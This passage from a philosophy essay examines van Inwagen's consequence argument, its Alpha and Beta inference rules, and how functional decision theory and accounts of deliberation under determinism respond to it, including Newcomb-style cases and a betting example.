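Let P₀ describe the whole state of the world at some time before there were people, let L be the laws, and let P be the proposition that our agent keeps her hand down. The argument, which the website The Information Philosopher also presents step by step, runs as follows:

1. □((P₀ & L) ⊃ P), by determinism.
2. □(P₀ ⊃ (L ⊃ P)), which is line 1 rearranged.
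3. N(P₀ ⊃ (L ⊃ P)), from line 2 by Alpha.
4. NP₀, because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L ⊃ P), from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NP, from lines 5 and 6 by Beta.

So she has no choice about keeping her hand down. According to Šuster's *Arguing about Free Will*, Lewis's reply depends on which sense of ability we use to read N. In the weak sense, line 6 is false, because she can do something such that, if she did it, a law would have been false. In the strong sense, the premises are true, but Beta is invalid.

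Beta has another problem. Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that Alpha and Beta together imply that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about "p and q". Suppose that someone could have tossed a coin but didn't. She had no choice about its not landing heads, because she couldn't have made it land heads, and the same goes for tails. But she did have a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails, because she could have tossed it.

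Van Inwagen responded by changing the meaning of N. As Sider's *Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument* presents the new meaning, a truth is unalterable if no one has ever been able to do anything that *might* have resulted in its being false. Tossing the coin might have made it land heads, so the fact that it did not land heads was alterable, and the counterexample fails.

Drescher in effect reverses the argument. He starts from the claim that he has a choice about his hand and concludes that he also has a choice about the state of the universe a billion years ago. He can therefore accept Beta and reject line 4.

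### A choice about mathematics

Critics have mostly attacked Beta, and many compatibilists keep Alpha. It seems obvious that nobody has a choice about whether 6288 + 1048 is 7336. Neither van Inwagen nor Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to FDT, but Alpha is relevant to it. It is a necessary truth that f(x) is "keep it down", so by Alpha the agent has never had a choice about it. If FDT literally means that she controls the output of her function, then FDT is incompatible with Alpha.

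This literal reading gives FDT an unusual reply to the consequence argument. Because her brain computes f and f(x) is "keep it down", the past and the laws entail that her hand stays down. If she has a choice about f(x), she also has a choice about whether the past and the laws entail this, and line 3 is false. She can then accept Beta and agree that the distant past and the laws are beyond her control, but she has to say that a logical truth is within her control.

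Someone who keeps Alpha can also construct a shorter argument aimed at FDT:

1. The agent has no choice about the fact that f(x) is "keep it down", by Alpha.
2. She has no choice about the fact that if f(x) is "keep it down", her hand stays down.
3. So, by Beta, she has no choice about her hand.

Most compatibilists could reject the second line. They would say that if she had raised her hand, her brain wouldn't have computed f correctly. But an agent who follows FDT holds fixed that her brain computes f and that her hand moves according to its output, so this reply doesn't fit how she deliberates.

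The work of a few philosophers might support the literal reading. Spencer (2016), in *Able to Do the Impossible*, argues against the widely held principle that an agent is able to do something only if it is possible for her to do it. In one kind of case, h is a true description of the past, l states the laws, and together they entail that a certain woman won't believe "h and l". She would have to believe "h and l" to know it, but if she believed it, it would be false, so she still wouldn't know it. It is therefore impossible for her to know it, yet Spencer holds that she is able to.

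Hausmann (2026), in *It Is Impossible to Be Able to Do the Impossible*, replies that nobody could have such an ability, because anyone who had it would have inconsistent obligations. The dispute is still open. Even if Spencer is right about what people are able to do, it would take a further argument to show that the agent's options include one on which f(x) has a different value.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent can follow FDT without taking a view on what she "really" can and cannot do, so they don't need the literal reading. She calculates what each output would lead to in her model and chooses the output with the best result. On this instrumental reading, she can agree with van Inwagen that nobody has a choice about f(x), just as someone can use a flat map without believing that the Earth is flat. Yudkowsky's "could" fits this reading well, because it is a label that records how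 far a search has got and implies nothing about whether mathematics could have been different.

The instrumental reading is easier to defend, but it makes the argument about equal control unnecessary. An agent who doesn't claim to control the output doesn't have to show that such a claim would be as good as the causal theorist's. But she does need a reason to trust the model, which still contains a counterpossible.

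### Options that are open for all the agent knows

Derk Pereboom and Dana Nelkin argue that an agent can deliberate without believing that more than one option is compatible with the past and the laws of nature. Roughly, Pereboom requires that the agent isn't already certain which option she will take, and that she believes her deliberation will make the difference. Nelkin similarly emphasises the agent's belief that her deliberation will explain what she does.

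An example from van Inwagen shows why ignorance alone isn't enough. Someone is in a room with two doors and knows that one is locked, but not which. She can deliberate about which handle to try, but it seems wrong to say that she can decide which door to leave by, because she doesn't believe that deciding on a door would get her through it. A determined agent, by contrast, can believe that she will raise her hand if she decides to raise it, and that she will keep it down if she decides to keep it down.

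The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel held that an agent who thinks her choice is predetermined can't consistently think that both acts are open. Sandgren and Williamson reply that, in Sobel's sense of "open", nobody who is convinced of determinism ever has two open acts, so his argument would rule out all deliberation by such people. They think the agent can treat both acts as open because she doesn't know which one the past and the laws of nature determine.

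Huw Price and Jenann Ismael also begin from the agent's standpoint. While an agent deliberates, a prediction of her choice has a peculiar status for her because she can apparently make it false by deciding otherwise. Price explains causation itself from this standpoint, in terms of what an agent can treat as a means to her ends. In *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016), Ismael argues that physical laws leave room for people to govern themselves. Like Spohn, who leaves the causes of an agent's act out of her model, Price and Ismael can accept that an observer might see the choice as settled.

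These accounts probably show that a determined agent can deliberate without contradicting herself. But an agent facing Newcomb's problem may satisfy all of Pereboom's and Nelkin's conditions and still not know whether to imagine the prediction changing with her choice.

### Deciding as learning

A more radical view denies that the agent controls anything. *Decisions are not about changing the world*, a 2018 essay, compares an agent to a passenger in a car who keeps improving her map of the landscape and believes she is driving. On this view, deciding is discovering which possible world is actual. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent gets the million in the possible world where she takes one box and doesn't get it in the one where she takes both. There is no possible world in which she takes both and gets the million, so she has nothing to puzzle over.

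The method is simple and avoids impossible suppositions, but it requires deciding which worlds to list. For the twins' dilemma, the essay lists a world in which both cooperate and one in which both defect, and excludes any in which they differ. If determinism is true and both will cooperate, the past and the laws also exclude the world in which both defect. Including that world therefore means letting the past or the laws vary, and the method needs a rule for how far.

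One reader fairly objected to the comparison with a passenger, because drivers really do steer their cars. A passenger's opinion about the route doesn't affect where the car goes, but an agent's comparison of her options helps produce her act. Making up her mind is how she learns what she will do.

Joyce's reply to Ahmed's bets applied a similar view to those bets, though not to ordinary choices. Sandgren and Williamson also test it with a case in which two people, Barbara and Ian, face the same pair of bets. The three hypotheses about the past and the laws each determine which bet a person takes:

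| | P (determines the second bet) | Q (determines the first bet) | R (determines the first bet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | $0 | −$100 | $200 |
| Second bet | $100 | $0 | $0 |

Barbara is almost certain of Q, and Ian is almost certain of R. If we set aside the combinations that would break a law, the second bet can only pay $100. The first bet would almost certainly cost Barbara $100 and pay Ian $200. So Barbara should take the second bet and Ian the first, although each hypothesis leaves them only one bet they could lawfully take. If they were only finding out what they will do, there would be no advice to give either of them. Yet Barbara would be making a mistake if she took the first bet, even though she has every reason to expect that she will.
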